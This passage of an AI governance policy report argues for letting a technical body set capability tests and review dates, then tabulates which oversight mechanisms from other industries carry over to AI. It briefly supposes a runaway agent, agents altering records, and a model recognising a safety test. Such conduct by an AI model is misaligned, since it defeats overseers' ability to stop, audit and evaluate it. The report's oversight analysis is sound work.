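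Lawmakers should keep specific tests out of the statute. If they had written AISI's 2025 tasks into law, the best models would now almost always pass the legal test. Lawmakers could instead let a technical body choose the tests and require it to publish a revised set on fixed dates.

The same body could adjust how often reviews take place. The law might require one every year or after every measured doubling in task length, whichever came first. A doubling every four months would mean three reviews a year, and if progress slowed until a doubling took three years, there would still be one a year. A stall, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely, would be the hardest case for vigilance, because dangerous systems would remain in use while public alarm faded. If progress continues at its present rate, the critical years may come before the rules have had time to weaken, and passing them early will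 matter more.

### Verdicts

Mechanisms that deal with people, money and access carry over to AI better than those that certify a machine. Institutions lose funding and attention in much the same way whatever the hazard, whereas a certificate for a particular model becomes useless once the developer changes the model. The Naval Reactors deputy director's warning about copying its methods applies to every mechanism judged favourably below.

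| Mechanism | Verdict | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protected budgets | Carries over | A levy works the same way for any technology. |
| Incident reports and precursor rankings | Carries over | Incidents are frequent enough to study. Analysts should rank them and not try to calculate an accident rate. |
| Voluntary reports without blame | Carries over | Staff can describe a mistake without understanding how the model works. |
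| Drills and planted signals for staff | Carries over | Developers can rehearse stopping a runaway agent and hide known bad records among those that reviewers check. |
| Investigation boards | Carries over | Investigators need a legal right to enter and copies of the records that agents cannot alter. |
| Plain reports of bad news to the chief | Carries over | The chief has to want bad news even when a rival is ahead. |
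| Inspectorates | Needs changing | Inspectors need continuous access, and enough pay to keep experts. |
| Periodic reviews and safety cases | Needs changing | Growth in capability and new permissions should trigger a review, with a fixed date as a backstop. |
| Yearly signed certification | Needs changing | The official should sign again after each major change to a model. |
| Strategic warning units | Needs changing | Analysts must revise their lists of indicators every few months. |
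| Insurers and mutuals | Needs changing | Developers need a legal duty to insure, and a mutual with so few members needs its own inspectors. |
| Safety tests of a model | Fails on its own | The model may recognise the test, so evaluators also need evidence from real use. |
| Certification of a fixed design | Fails | Records can prove what a pipe contains, but no record can prove what a model will do. |
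| Trust in a clean record | Fails | Much of the record comes from models that developers have since replaced. |
| Fixed fees with no bonuses | Fails | Developers have many customers and rivals that compete on speed. |
| Commemoration of a shared disaster | Fails for now | AI developers have no disaster of their own to commemorate, though they can study those of other industries. |
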